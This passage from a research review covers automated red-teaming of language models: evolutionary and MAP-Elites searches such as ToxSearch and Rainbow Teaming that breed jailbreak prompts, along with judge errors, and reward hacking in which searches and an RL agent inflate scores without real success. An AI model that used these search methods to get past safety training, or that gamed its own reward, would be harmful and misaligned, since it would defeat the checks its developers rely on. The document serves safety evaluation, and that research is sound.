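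This would be premature convergence in the classical sense only if the search had also missed a better solution. The top-50 scores give no evidence of one, since no other configuration had a higher median. The collapsed search mostly missed other prompts that scored about as well, so the result is better described as a loss of coverage, as with drift onto one of two equal peaks. A developer who used these prompts to repair the model would have had many versions of the same few failures.

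A worse failure might not have shown up in the scores, which can't go above 1. Once prompts score 0.9 or more, the judge has little room to distinguish a serious reply from a much worse one. People would have to compare the replies to learn whether the wider search found anything worse.

The early ToxSearch runs with a fixed population are a better candidate for classical premature convergence. They settled on one topic and found no toxic replies, although later versions showed that prompts could elicit them. Plain ToxSearch may be another candidate, since its median score in November was 0.60 while other searches reached 0.80 with the same target, judge and starting prompts, but it might only have been slower. Longer runs would help to tell which, because only a slow search would begin to catch up.

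### One small target and a changing judge

All this evidence comes from one model with eight billion parameters, which served as both target and mutator. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, using a simpler evolutionary search called EvoTox. Domain experts judged replies to the evolved prompts significantly more toxic than replies to the original prompts, whereas Shelar and Desell relied on automated judges.

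In their only test on other targets, Shelar and Desell tried 437 of the best prompts from the original ToxSearch runs once each on six other models. The average toxicity was 0.342 on the original target and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others. The real drop may be smaller, because they had selected the prompts for high scores on the original target and didn't score them there again. Llama 3.2 3B refused 44% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused none. These results don't show whether species would help on a larger model or one with stronger safety training.

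The judge is also hard to hold constant. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the first three studies with the same judge. The November study used the latest version of OpenAI's moderation model, which OpenAI may update without renaming.

There were few runs partly because they are slow. In November, a run with species took a median of 18 to 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so the 40 runs needed roughly 800 hours. Every run within a study also began with the same prompts, so repeating a run shows how much the results depend on chance in the edits and replies, but not how much they depend on the starting prompts. This matters most for coverage, because Shelar and Desell named the topics after the starting prompts. A kind of failure unlike any of those 50 would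 have had no label of its own, so the search might have found it without increasing the count.

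## Rainbow Teaming: a grid of attack types instead of one population

An older approach to keeping prompts varied fixes the groups in advance instead of letting species form during the search. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to red-team language models with MAP-Elites. One side of its grid lists ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

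### Choosing the cell before writing the prompt

Ordinary MAP-Elites finds a candidate's cell only after making the candidate. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and asks the mutator to write a prompt for it:

1. Pick a parent prompt from the grid, with equal chances for all.
2. Pick a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts score low.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent twice, once for the new risk category and once for the new attack style.
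4. Discard the result if its wording overlaps too much with the parent's.
5. Send it to the target, and let the judge compare the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

With the settings Samvelyan and colleagues used, a weak cell scoring 0.5 is about 150 times as likely to be the destination as a cell scoring 1. A plain genetic algorithm favors high scores instead.

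Choosing the cell in advance also avoids the need for a classifier, which might sort prompts wrongly, and keeps the mutator from skipping whole categories. The drawback is that nobody checks whether the finished prompt belongs in its cell.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each iteration handled at least 16 prompts, so a run produced at least 32,000 candidates, compared with 2,000 evaluations in Shelar and Desell's November runs.

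### A full grid of near-copies

A grid with 100 successful prompts may still contain only a few different ones, because the categories overlap. If a prompt works because of a trick that has little to do with its topic, a small edit can make it pass for a prompt on another topic. If the edited version wins that cell too, the grid holds two copies, which doubles the chance of picking one as a parent. Copies can spread this way until they hold most of the cells, just as they can take over an ordinary population, but the grid still looks full.

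The overlap check in step 4 is meant to prevent this. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times with the check and three times without it:

| Measure | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, judged by GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU (overlap between prompts, lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences, lower is more varied) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
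| Compression ratio of the text (lower is more varied) | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The compression ratio measures how repetitive the text is. A standard compression program shrinks the text to less than a sixth of its size without the check, and to about a third with it. The check discarded about 24% of the mutator's prompts.

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have preferred the search that had lost its variety. The near-copies do reveal a real failure that occurs across categories, but the grid counts it many times. As with the collapsed ToxSearch population, this is clearer evidence of lost coverage than of premature convergence.

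The check also compares a prompt only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can both differ from it and still resemble each other. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework that reimplements many attack methods, reports a diversity score below 0.001 for its version of Rainbow Teaming, compared with 0.82 for the most varied method. Its version had a grid but still produced nearly identical prompts for different requests, though it may differ from the original in ways that matter.

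### What the stepping stones contribute

Samvelyan and colleagues expected prompts in one cell to serve as stepping stones to prompts in other cells, and they tested two versions of the method that prevented this. One ignored the grid's past prompts and wrote every candidate from scratch. The other kept them as parents but rewrote each only for its own cell. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2 7B than the full method.

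The result for the same-cell version suggests that prompts are useful outside their own cells, but the test changes two things at once. If every candidate stays in its parent's cell and all parents are equally likely to be chosen, the search also loses its preference for weak cells. Some of the drop could come from evaluating candidates in cells that already had effective prompts.

These stepping stones also differ from the ones in the maze, where the route to the exit ran through low-scoring positions. In Rainbow Teaming, a prompt that already works for fraud may, after a rewrite, work for cybercrime. This transfer between successful prompts could happen even on a landscape with no deception.

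A question-answering version of the method is more like the maze. It searched for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B answered worse than the larger Llama 2 70B, using a grid of topics, question words and question lengths. A successful question scored 1. An unsuccessful one scored 0.1 and could enter the grid only if its cell was empty, so that later questions could build on it.

| Measure | With past questions | Written from scratch |
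|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of cells filled) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mean score | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The search without past questions left gaps mainly among the short questions. Its loss was probably larger than the seven-point drop in coverage, because a cell counts as filled even if its question failed. If the mean score is averaged over filled cells, successful questions occupied about 87% of the grid with past questions and about 69% without them.

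### What a filled cell can show

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, distinguish these two kinds of coverage. They call a cell visited if the search tried at least one valid candidate in it, and count it towards exploit coverage only if the search found a verified failure in it. They tested models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, and defined a failure as an edit that made a correct solution wrong while raising its score.

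They also prove that knowing the share of cells a developer has repaired isn't enough to bound the severity of the worst remaining failure. On an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, they repaired every cell that the search had reached. The worst remaining failure was 95% as severe as the original worst when the search had reached either 55% or 82% of the cells, and 62% as severe when it had reached 96%.

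A cell may still contain other failures after the model has been retrained on the prompts found there. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B on prompts from 12 grids, then tested it on prompts from three more. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming afresh on the retrained model, the rate was 39%. The categories were the same, so the new search had found failures within them that the old prompts did not represent. Retraining helped, but the test on held-out prompts overstated how much.

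### More prompts in each cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps more than one prompt in each cell to represent the cell better. Dang, Ngo and Hy argue that storing only the best prompt makes each cell converge too early and throws away useful parents. Their version adds every new prompt that scores above 0.6. It also has the judge score each prompt separately instead of comparing prompts, so the search can compute the scores in parallel.

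Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming ended with 100. Most of that difference comes from Rainbow Teaming's storage rule, which keeps one prompt per cell and so limits the total to 100. Both methods had a diversity score of about 0.84, but Dang and colleagues calculated RainbowPlus's score using only the best prompt from each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too long. The score therefore doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts are different attacks or paraphrases.

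The reduced set also had a higher success rate, about 96% compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming on one of the six starting datasets. This doesn't establish that early convergence within cells was the problem, because RainbowPlus changed the scoring as well as the storage. Dang and colleagues also used a mutator with three billion parameters, while the original Rainbow Teaming used one with 70 billion. A better test would store several prompts per cell and keep everything else the same.

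### Checking which cell a prompt belongs in

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead uses judge models to place each finished prompt in the grid. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, assigns the prompt to one of 14 risk categories, and in the main experiments GPT-4.1 assigns it to one of 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. The system also trains four small language models to write the prompts, each covering some of the styles.

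When Wang and colleagues sorted the output of several methods in this way, Rainbow Teaming covered far less of the grid:

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 98% |

In the original study, Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether each reply violated the risk category assigned to its prompt, and Llama Guard classified 95% of the replies from Llama 2 7B as violations. Wang and colleagues tested which category fitted each reply best. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a reply about planning a fraud could violate a "criminal planning" category and still fit better under fraud. Replies with different labels can therefore end up in the same cell. The original study also didn't check the attack styles.

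The new system had an advantage in this comparison because it trained its prompt writers on the outputs of the same judges that later measured coverage. Wang and colleagues partly checked for this by having another model, Qwen 3.6, label the styles again. Total toxicity across the grid fell by only 2% to 10%, and their system still came first. They kept the same judge for risk categories and toxicity, and left the effect of choosing other categories to future work.

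A cell can also count toward the 96% coverage even if the target didn't fail there. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average toxicity score of a filled cell was about 0.69, so some of the prompts were probably weak.

### Grids that stay partly empty

Some later grids have far more cells than the search fills. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) replaced named categories with two continuous scales, which measure how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority the writer claims. A language model rates each prompt on both scales to place it in a 25-by-25 grid. They compared MAP-Elites with PAIR, which uses a language model to refine prompts but has no grid, and gave each method 15,000 queries.

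| Target | Cells filled, MAP-Elites | Cells filled, PAIR | Cells scoring above 0.5, MAP-Elites | Cells scoring above 0.5, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 61% | 370 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 63% | 146 | 73 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 59% | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the method without a grid filled far more cells, but MAP-Elites found twice as many cells with serious failures. On GPT-5 Mini, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than on either other target but found no serious failures. The number of cells filled therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many serious failures a method finds. Counting serious failures is the better measure, and by that measure the grid helped on both of the vulnerable models.

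Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, evolved short recipes for prompts instead of their wording. Each recipe specifies a strategy, a way of encoding the text and a few other elements, and a program turns it into a prompt. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. The search filled 36 of them (16.7%), and the number of filled cells levelled off by about generation 20 of 30.

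Mitra concludes that the budget was large enough for such a compact space, but 180 cells were still empty. Too few attempts is unlikely to explain any missing combinations of strategy and encoding, because 30 generations of 30 candidates make 900 attempts, and 900 random recipes would almost certainly include all 36 combinations. The search may have lost its variety and kept returning to the same recipes. Alternatively, the strategy and encoding may largely determine a prompt's length, which would make many of the empty cells impossible to fill. Counting the different recipes in the last ten generations would help to distinguish these explanations.

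For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four targets, every strategy's best score was 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply. This plateau gave selection little guidance, and a larger grid wouldn't provide more.

### Kinds of failure that nobody named

The main objection to these grids is that they find only the kinds of failure their designers thought of. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list their hand-picked categories as a limitation. *T-MAP* (2026) uses the same two features, risk category and attack style, for AI agents that operate software tools. An agent's failure may depend on the order in which it uses those tools, and neither feature describes that order.

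Rainbow Teaming can still record a kind of failure that its grid doesn't list, because its judge picks the more harmful of two replies. But the search doesn't target unlisted kinds. If it finds one by accident, it stores the prompt under the wrong label and may later replace it with a prompt that causes a worse failure of a listed kind. Because the grid has no cell for the unlisted kind, the developer won't see an empty cell that reveals the gap.

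People who look for failures by hand have a similar problem. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 manual exercises and automated methods and concluded that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and method, changing only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between, so a category's breadth matters as well as its subject. Feffer and colleagues measured attack success, so the simulations don't show how many unnamed harms each set of instructions missed.

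An alternative to a fixed list of categories is to group the attacks after the search. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) did this with successful attacks on a Llama 3 model and found 14 topics and nine families of tactics, which largely matched the categories in the earlier work WildTeaming. A more aggressive search produced 24 topics, but these were finer divisions of much the same subject matter. Clustering can sort only the attacks a search has found, and this search drew its material from WildTeaming's list.

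Grouping prompts during the search could in principle make room for new kinds of prompts as they appear. Shelar and Desell's species do this with some clustering methods but not others. *CoFiBreak* (2026) trains an attacking model to vary its strategies, but acknowledges that its fixed list of strategies can't take in new ones during training. It suggests using learned clusters instead, but warns that they may make training unstable.

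A language model can also propose the categories. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) keeps a library of attack types, some from human researchers and some from an AI agent. Against Llama 3.1 70B, it reports a success rate of 0.75 with only the human types, 0.78 with only the agent's and 0.82 with both. But success rates don't measure how many kinds of failure the attacks find, and the agent's suggestions may overlap heavily with the human ones.

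A list of strategies may not even be necessary. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared two multi-turn attack methods. Crescendo follows one general strategy and relies on random variation in the wording, while X-Teaming uses a different named strategy in each run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming improved more slowly. This is good evidence that attacks can succeed without named strategies, but weaker evidence about coverage, since many conversations could have exposed the same weakness.

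None of these experiments tests the objection directly. Researchers could test it by removing two of the ten risk categories from a grid, running the search and having people check the results for failures in those two categories. They could then run a search with learned categories on the same budget and starting prompts, none of which should concern the removed categories. The objection would gain real support if the search with learned categories found failures in the removed categories and the fixed grid missed them.

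## When the judge's score is not the harm

Grids and species determine which prompts compete with each other, but the judge's score determines which of them survive. That score is the number that a keyword rule, a classifier or a language model gives to the target model's reply. Selection acts only on this number, not on the harm the reply would do to a reader or help someone to do. Descriptions of evolutionary red-teaming often confuse the two by saying that the fitness is the model's harmful output. The distinction made no difference in the x² problem, because the only goal there was a high score.

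### Three judges of the same attacks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far a judge's score can differ from the actual harm. They ran eight attack methods against three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and judged the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts a success whenever a reply contains no stock refusal phrase. A fine-tuned classifier gives the reply a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, applies a rubric covering whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

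| Attack method | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight methods under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated replies from one model, they found that 31 only turned the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help anyone. The classifier gave AutoDAN a much lower rate than the rubric did, so it isn't just a more lenient judge.

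Samvelyan and colleagues found a similar gap when they used Rainbow Teaming to look for 100 specific harmful behaviours. One classifier counted eight successes among 1,000 prompts, covering seven behaviours, while Llama Guard, the safety classifier, counted 66, covering 41.

Such errors matter more in a search. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time. With 50 chances per request, it will record at least one false success for about 39.5% of requests, even if the target never produces a harmful reply. An evolutionary search also breeds from the misjudged prompts. If the error was an accident of one reply, a prompt's offspring probably won't repeat it. But if something in the prompt reliably causes the error, the offspring can inherit that feature, and selection will spread it.

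### Selecting on a classifier's score

Samvelyan and colleagues tested this directly by changing Rainbow Teaming's judge. The usual judge, Llama 2 70B, compares replies. In the alternative version, Llama Guard scored each reply's probability of being unsafe, and a new prompt replaced the one in its cell whenever its reply scored higher. They ran both versions against Llama 2 7B and measured the success of each with Llama Guard and with GPT-4, which had played no part in selection.

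Selecting prompts by Llama Guard's probability gave a higher success rate according to Llama Guard but a lower one according to GPT-4. The prompts also looked worse on inspection. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. The scores soon reached the maximum of 1.0, after which the search replaced few prompts, while the version that compared replies kept replacing them throughout the run.

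GPT-4 was an imperfect substitute for human judgement here. On a separate sample of 100 replies, it agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, compared with 78% for Llama Guard and 83% between the annotators themselves. These figures are less impressive than they look, because raters who labelled at random with the same overall rates would agree 56% to 61% of the time. Good agreement on such a sample also doesn't guarantee good agreement on replies that a search has selected because one judge scores them highly.

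Samvelyan later gave a fuller account to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), for *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' stories about AI systems finding unexpected solutions. The first version of Rainbow Teaming used a classifier's probability as its fitness score. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier labelled safe replies as unsafe, and ineffective prompts filled the grid. The account is a recollection and gives no counts, but it supports the reward-hacking explanation because it describes replies that were actually safe.

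Human experts checked one of the published experiments, in which Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a model assist with cyberattacks. The search used a grid of ten attack tactics and ten prompt lengths. Two language models judged whether each reply was malicious, and the final success rate came from the same judging method.

| Target | Automated success rate | Success rate according to human experts |
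|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The automated rates come from three runs per target and the human rates from a single run. A search that keeps whatever its judge accepts will tend towards a perfect rate on that judge, however accurate the judge is, so the column of 1.00s is weak evidence of harm. The experts' lower figures don't prove reward hacking, though, because a judge with an ordinary rate of false alarms would also have let some harmless replies into the grid.

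A search can also exploit errors in the labels used to measure coverage. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to sort them into a MAP-Elites grid by the skills they required. In one test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments listing skills the puzzle didn't need. The second model copied these into its labels, and as a result simple, unrelated puzzles filled most of the grid. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. Red-teaming systems that use a model to sort prompts into cells could have the same weakness, which would make their coverage figures too high.

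### Saturation, reward hacking and deception

A score can also go wrong without rewarding harmless replies. The table gives invented examples of three effects. In each example, a judge scores replies from 0 to 1 and experts rate their real harm from 0 to 10.

| Effect | Prompt | Judge's score | Harm according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A | 1.00 | 5 |
| Saturation | B | 1.00 | 9 |
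| Reward hacking | C | 0.90 | 8 |
| Reward hacking | D | 0.99 | 0 |
| Deception | E, the parent | 0.30 | 1 |
| Deception | F, one edit from E | 0.60 | 2 |
| Deception | G, another edit of E | 0.10 | 2 |
| Deception | H, one edit from G | 0.95 | 9 |

Saturation means that no higher score is available, so the top of the scale is in effect a plateau. If prompt A already holds a cell, prompt B can't replace it, because B's score isn't higher. The judge is right that both replies are harmful, but the search keeps A, whose reply is milder.

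In the reward-hacking example, prompt D might produce a jumble of alarming words that wouldn't help anyone cause harm. The judge still scores D above prompt C, which gets a harmful reply. A longer search makes this worse because it has more chances to find prompts like D.

In a deceptive landscape, as in a trap function, the scores along the way lead the search away from the best solution. The judge correctly gives H the highest score of the four prompts, but a search starting from E will select F over G and may never reach H. If no further edit of F raises the score, the search stops there with a mildly harmful reply and a fairly high score.

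Scoring every possible prompt instead of searching would find H in the deception example, but it would still choose D in the reward-hacking example and leave A and B tied in the saturation example. A finer scale can fix saturation, and a more accurate judge can fix reward hacking. Deception can remain even when the judge is perfectly accurate, because real harm may itself fall before it rises. The search then has to keep some low-scoring prompts, as MAP-Elites does.

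Rainbow Teaming's comparison of judges is clear evidence of saturation and, together with Samvelyan's later account, fairly good evidence of reward hacking. It doesn't show that the fitness landscape was deceptive, because Rainbow Teaming didn't track how prompts improved from one step to the next.

### Whether gains in score lead towards harm

The best evidence on deception comes from research on how to score attacks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, separate a model's willingness to answer from the quality of its answer. Their rubric, which Nguyen and colleagues later adapted, calculates

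score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge scores the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and these scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1 for the formula. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 2 for being convincing therefore scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to prompts from 17 attack methods, then compared several automated judges' scores with the median human rating.

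| Judge | Average error (positive means too high) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| A GPT-4 judge from earlier work | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The correlation measures how similarly the judge and the human raters ranked the attack methods against one target, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A negative value means the judge tended to rank highly the methods that people ranked low. OpenAI's moderation model did poorly on this measure, and Shelar and Desell used a newer version of it as the fitness function in their November experiments. The result may not carry over, because they used its score for illicit content rather than its overall verdict, but it is a reason to check their best prompts by hand.

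Souly and colleagues suspected that most earlier judges scored replies too high because attacks often make a target less capable, and these judges paid too little attention to the quality of its answers. To test this, they applied 37 attack methods to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, so that differences between its replies would reflect ability rather than willingness. The methods that most often overcame refusals in three safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's marks on 171 harmless exam questions. For example, an attack that disguises a request with an unusual encoding may get past a model's safety training but also make the request harder to understand.

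A search that rewarded any reply other than a refusal would therefore often favour methods that make the replies less useful. Nguyen and colleagues' later results are consistent with this. Their published rates for eight methods give a rank correlation with the rubric of about −0.46 for keyword matching and −0.55 for the classifier. Eight methods are too few to establish a general pattern, and nobody had formally validated their version of the rubric against human ratings.

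This is close to deception but doesn't quite show it, because each data point is a complete attack method, whereas deception concerns the small changes within a search. Keyword matching also gives full marks to an empty answer, so a search that ended with one would have hacked the score rather than followed a bad route to a good solution.

Deception could occur even with the StrongREJECT rubric. The first prompts to score above zero might overcome refusals by confusing the model. Improving them further could require removing the confusion, which would bring back the refusals and return the score to zero. But Souly and colleagues found that PAIR and a persuasion-based method both got relatively useful replies, so a search might instead move gradually towards prompts of that kind. Neither study followed a search closely enough to show which happens.

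The rubric also scores every refusal exactly zero, so if the model refuses all the early prompts, selection could have no basis for choosing among them. Shelar and Desell penalize refusals less heavily, which leaves some differences for selection to act on. A good measure of the final result can therefore be a poor guide early in a search.

Dharna and colleagues describe a clearer example from the video game Minecraft, where researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to make increasingly advanced tools. A glitch let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward system counted the item anyway. The agent learned to collect this reward, but then lacked the working crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe and earn later rewards. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason the training failed. An agent pretrained on the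 opening minutes of human games, when players make these basic items properly, avoided the problem. The reward hack also had the effect of deception, because an easy gain led the agent away from larger ones. It is still unknown whether the same thing happens to prompts.

### Comparing two replies

Rainbow Teaming adopted pairwise comparison, which avoids saturation because it has no top score. In the constructed example, a judge that compared A's reply with B's could rank B's as worse, even though both score 1.00. Samvelyan and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that language models' judgements match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one.

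However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing replies. One version used Llama 2 70B to compare replies and the other used Llama Guard to score them, so both the judge and the method changed. They could have separated the two effects by asking Llama 2 70B to score each reply on its own.

The steady replacement of prompts in the grid is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The judge's instructions are to pick the more harmful of two replies, with no option to answer "neither". If both replies are harmless, the judge may still pick the new one, which changes the grid without improving it. A developer still needs another judge to count how many of the final prompts work.

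Comparing replies also takes more model calls. The judge can favour a reply because of its position, so Rainbow Teaming repeats the comparison with the order swapped and takes a majority vote. Four of the seven model calls in each iteration go to the judge, two to the mutator and one to the target.

### More detailed rubrics and independent judges

A rubric can make a score harder to hack by requiring more than the absence of a refusal. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated sampling, Llama 2 7B answered each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times. Keyword matching counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the rubric for 50%. One researcher's informal reading of the replies put the rate at about 42%, so the rubric's figure was the closest of the three but still somewhat high.

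Instructions can score well on the rubric for being specific and convincing even when they are wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore uses a modified StrongREJECT rubric that grades how correct the reply is, with the lowest mark if someone who followed it would almost certainly fail. Correctness is a better criterion for dangerous instructions, but the judge has to know the subject well enough to assess it.

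The most direct comparison of rubrics with a single detector comes from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at NVIDIA, trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. In early experiments, they gave it one goal at a time and rewarded it whenever an automatic detector found the intended behaviour in the target's reply. The malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code, because whether code is malicious depends heavily on context. The attacking model learned to make vague requests that often led the target to return some code.

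Padmakumar and colleagues then trained the model on 15 goals at once, with a separate rubric of five yes-or-no questions for each. This time they found no significant examples of reward hacking, and the attacks were more detailed. They suggest that the varied rubrics and detailed instructions together prevented the hacking. Since both changed along with the number of goals, the experiment can't show how much the rubrics contributed. They give no counts of hacks in either setup and had no human evaluation.

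The average success rate on the training goals, scored by the rubrics, rose from 34% before training to 85% afterwards. On six new goals, scored by the detectors, it rose from 21% to 29%. At least some of the improvement therefore carried over to judges that hadn't supplied the reward, which is somewhat reassuring. The second gain may be smaller because the judge changed, because the goals were unfamiliar, or both.

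Nguyen and colleagues recommend using separate judges to guide the search and to report the final result, though they admit that their own study didn't always do this. A separate judge helps most when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. If each judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.25%. But prompts strange enough to confuse one language model may also confuse another, as Samvelyan's account suggests, in which case the second judge offers much less protection.

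People can catch errors that the automated judges share, but paying them to score every candidate would be too expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human ratings of 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 each. At that price, rating the 100 prompts in a finished Rainbow Teaming grid would cost about $184, while rating the 32,000 or more candidates from a full run would cost at least $59,000. Cybersecurity experts would presumably charge more. A human check is therefore practical at the end of a search. It can then remove false successes from the results, but it can't recover the harmful prompts that the search discarded in their favour.

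## Measured landscapes of prompts: smooth, rugged, flat or deceptive?

A search can stall even if its judge is accurate, because progress also depends on how scores change from one prompt to the next. Researchers can study this by scoring many prompts and checking whether similar prompts get similar scores, without running a search. Several groups have done this for harmless tasks, such as spotting an error in a sentence. Their results differ, partly because they picked their prompts in different ways.

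### Ruggedness, plateaus and noise

A landscape is rugged if neighbouring candidates often have very different scores. Rugged landscapes usually have many local optima. On a plateau, like those of the Royal Road functions, neighbours have the same score. Noise means that the same candidate can get a different score each time, as a prompt does when the target's reply varies.

Deception differs from all of these because a deceptive score consistently leads the search away from the best solution. Averaging several replies reduces noise, for example, but it would only make the misleading slope of a trap function clearer.

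One landscape can have several of these features. Weise and colleagues show that a function can look smooth overall but rugged or flat in a small region, so a search can run into new difficulties as it approaches the best solution.

### Two ways to measure a landscape

Researchers can measure ruggedness with autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the scores of candidates a given distance apart. If a random walk from neighbour to neighbour passes through the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, the correlation between each score and the next is 0.60, which indicates a fairly smooth landscape. If the same scores came in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3, the correlation would be −0.84, which indicates a rugged one.

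Fitness-distance correlation, which Jones and Forrest introduced, compares each candidate's score with its distance from the best solution. The five-bit trap gives a small example, next to an easy problem that just counts the 1s:

| Number of 1s | Strings | Distance from 11111 | Score for counting 1s | Score in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
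| 3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Over all 32 strings, the correlation is −1 for counting and +0.59 for the trap. A strongly negative value means that scores rise as the search gets closer to the best solution. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, a 2025 paper on biological landscapes, describes such landscapes as easy to navigate. A positive value suggests that the landscape is deceptive.

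Autocorrelation can't give that warning. It doesn't change if every score is turned upside down, so a slope that leads away from the best solution looks as smooth as one that leads towards it. Strings of 100 bits show this clearly:

| Landscape | Autocorrelation one bit apart | Fitness-distance correlation | Steps that leave the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 1s | 0.98 | −1 | None |
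| One 100-bit trap | 0.98 | Almost +1 | None |
| Unrelated random scores | About 0 | About 0 | Almost none |
| Every string scores 0 except the best | Nothing to correlate | Nothing to correlate | Almost all |

The last column measures plateaus. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026) calculates this measure as the share of steps on a random walk that change the score by at most a small amount ε.

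Noise can make a smooth landscape look rugged. If half the variation in scores comes from noise, a true autocorrelation of 0.98 appears as 0.49. Researchers can check for this by scoring each candidate twice. If the two scores correlate at only about 0.5, noise explains the low autocorrelation.

A more basic limitation of fitness-distance correlation is that it requires knowing the best solution. Jones and Forrest recommend it for problems where that is known, but nobody knows the best prompt for a realistic task. Ruggedness is easier to measure but less useful for predicting how well a search will do. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) compared several ruggedness measures on artificial landscapes, including one where low peaks had large basins of attraction, and found that none reliably indicated how easy a landscape was to navigate.

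### Two sets of prompts for the same task

*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of prompt landscapes. The prompts asked a Llama 3.2 model to check a statement for errors. There were 100 test cases, ten for each of ten kinds of error, such as grammar, logic and arithmetic. Each case had a correct version and a version with one error. A second Llama 3.2 model compared the answers with the known truth, and a prompt's fitness was the accuracy of its answers.

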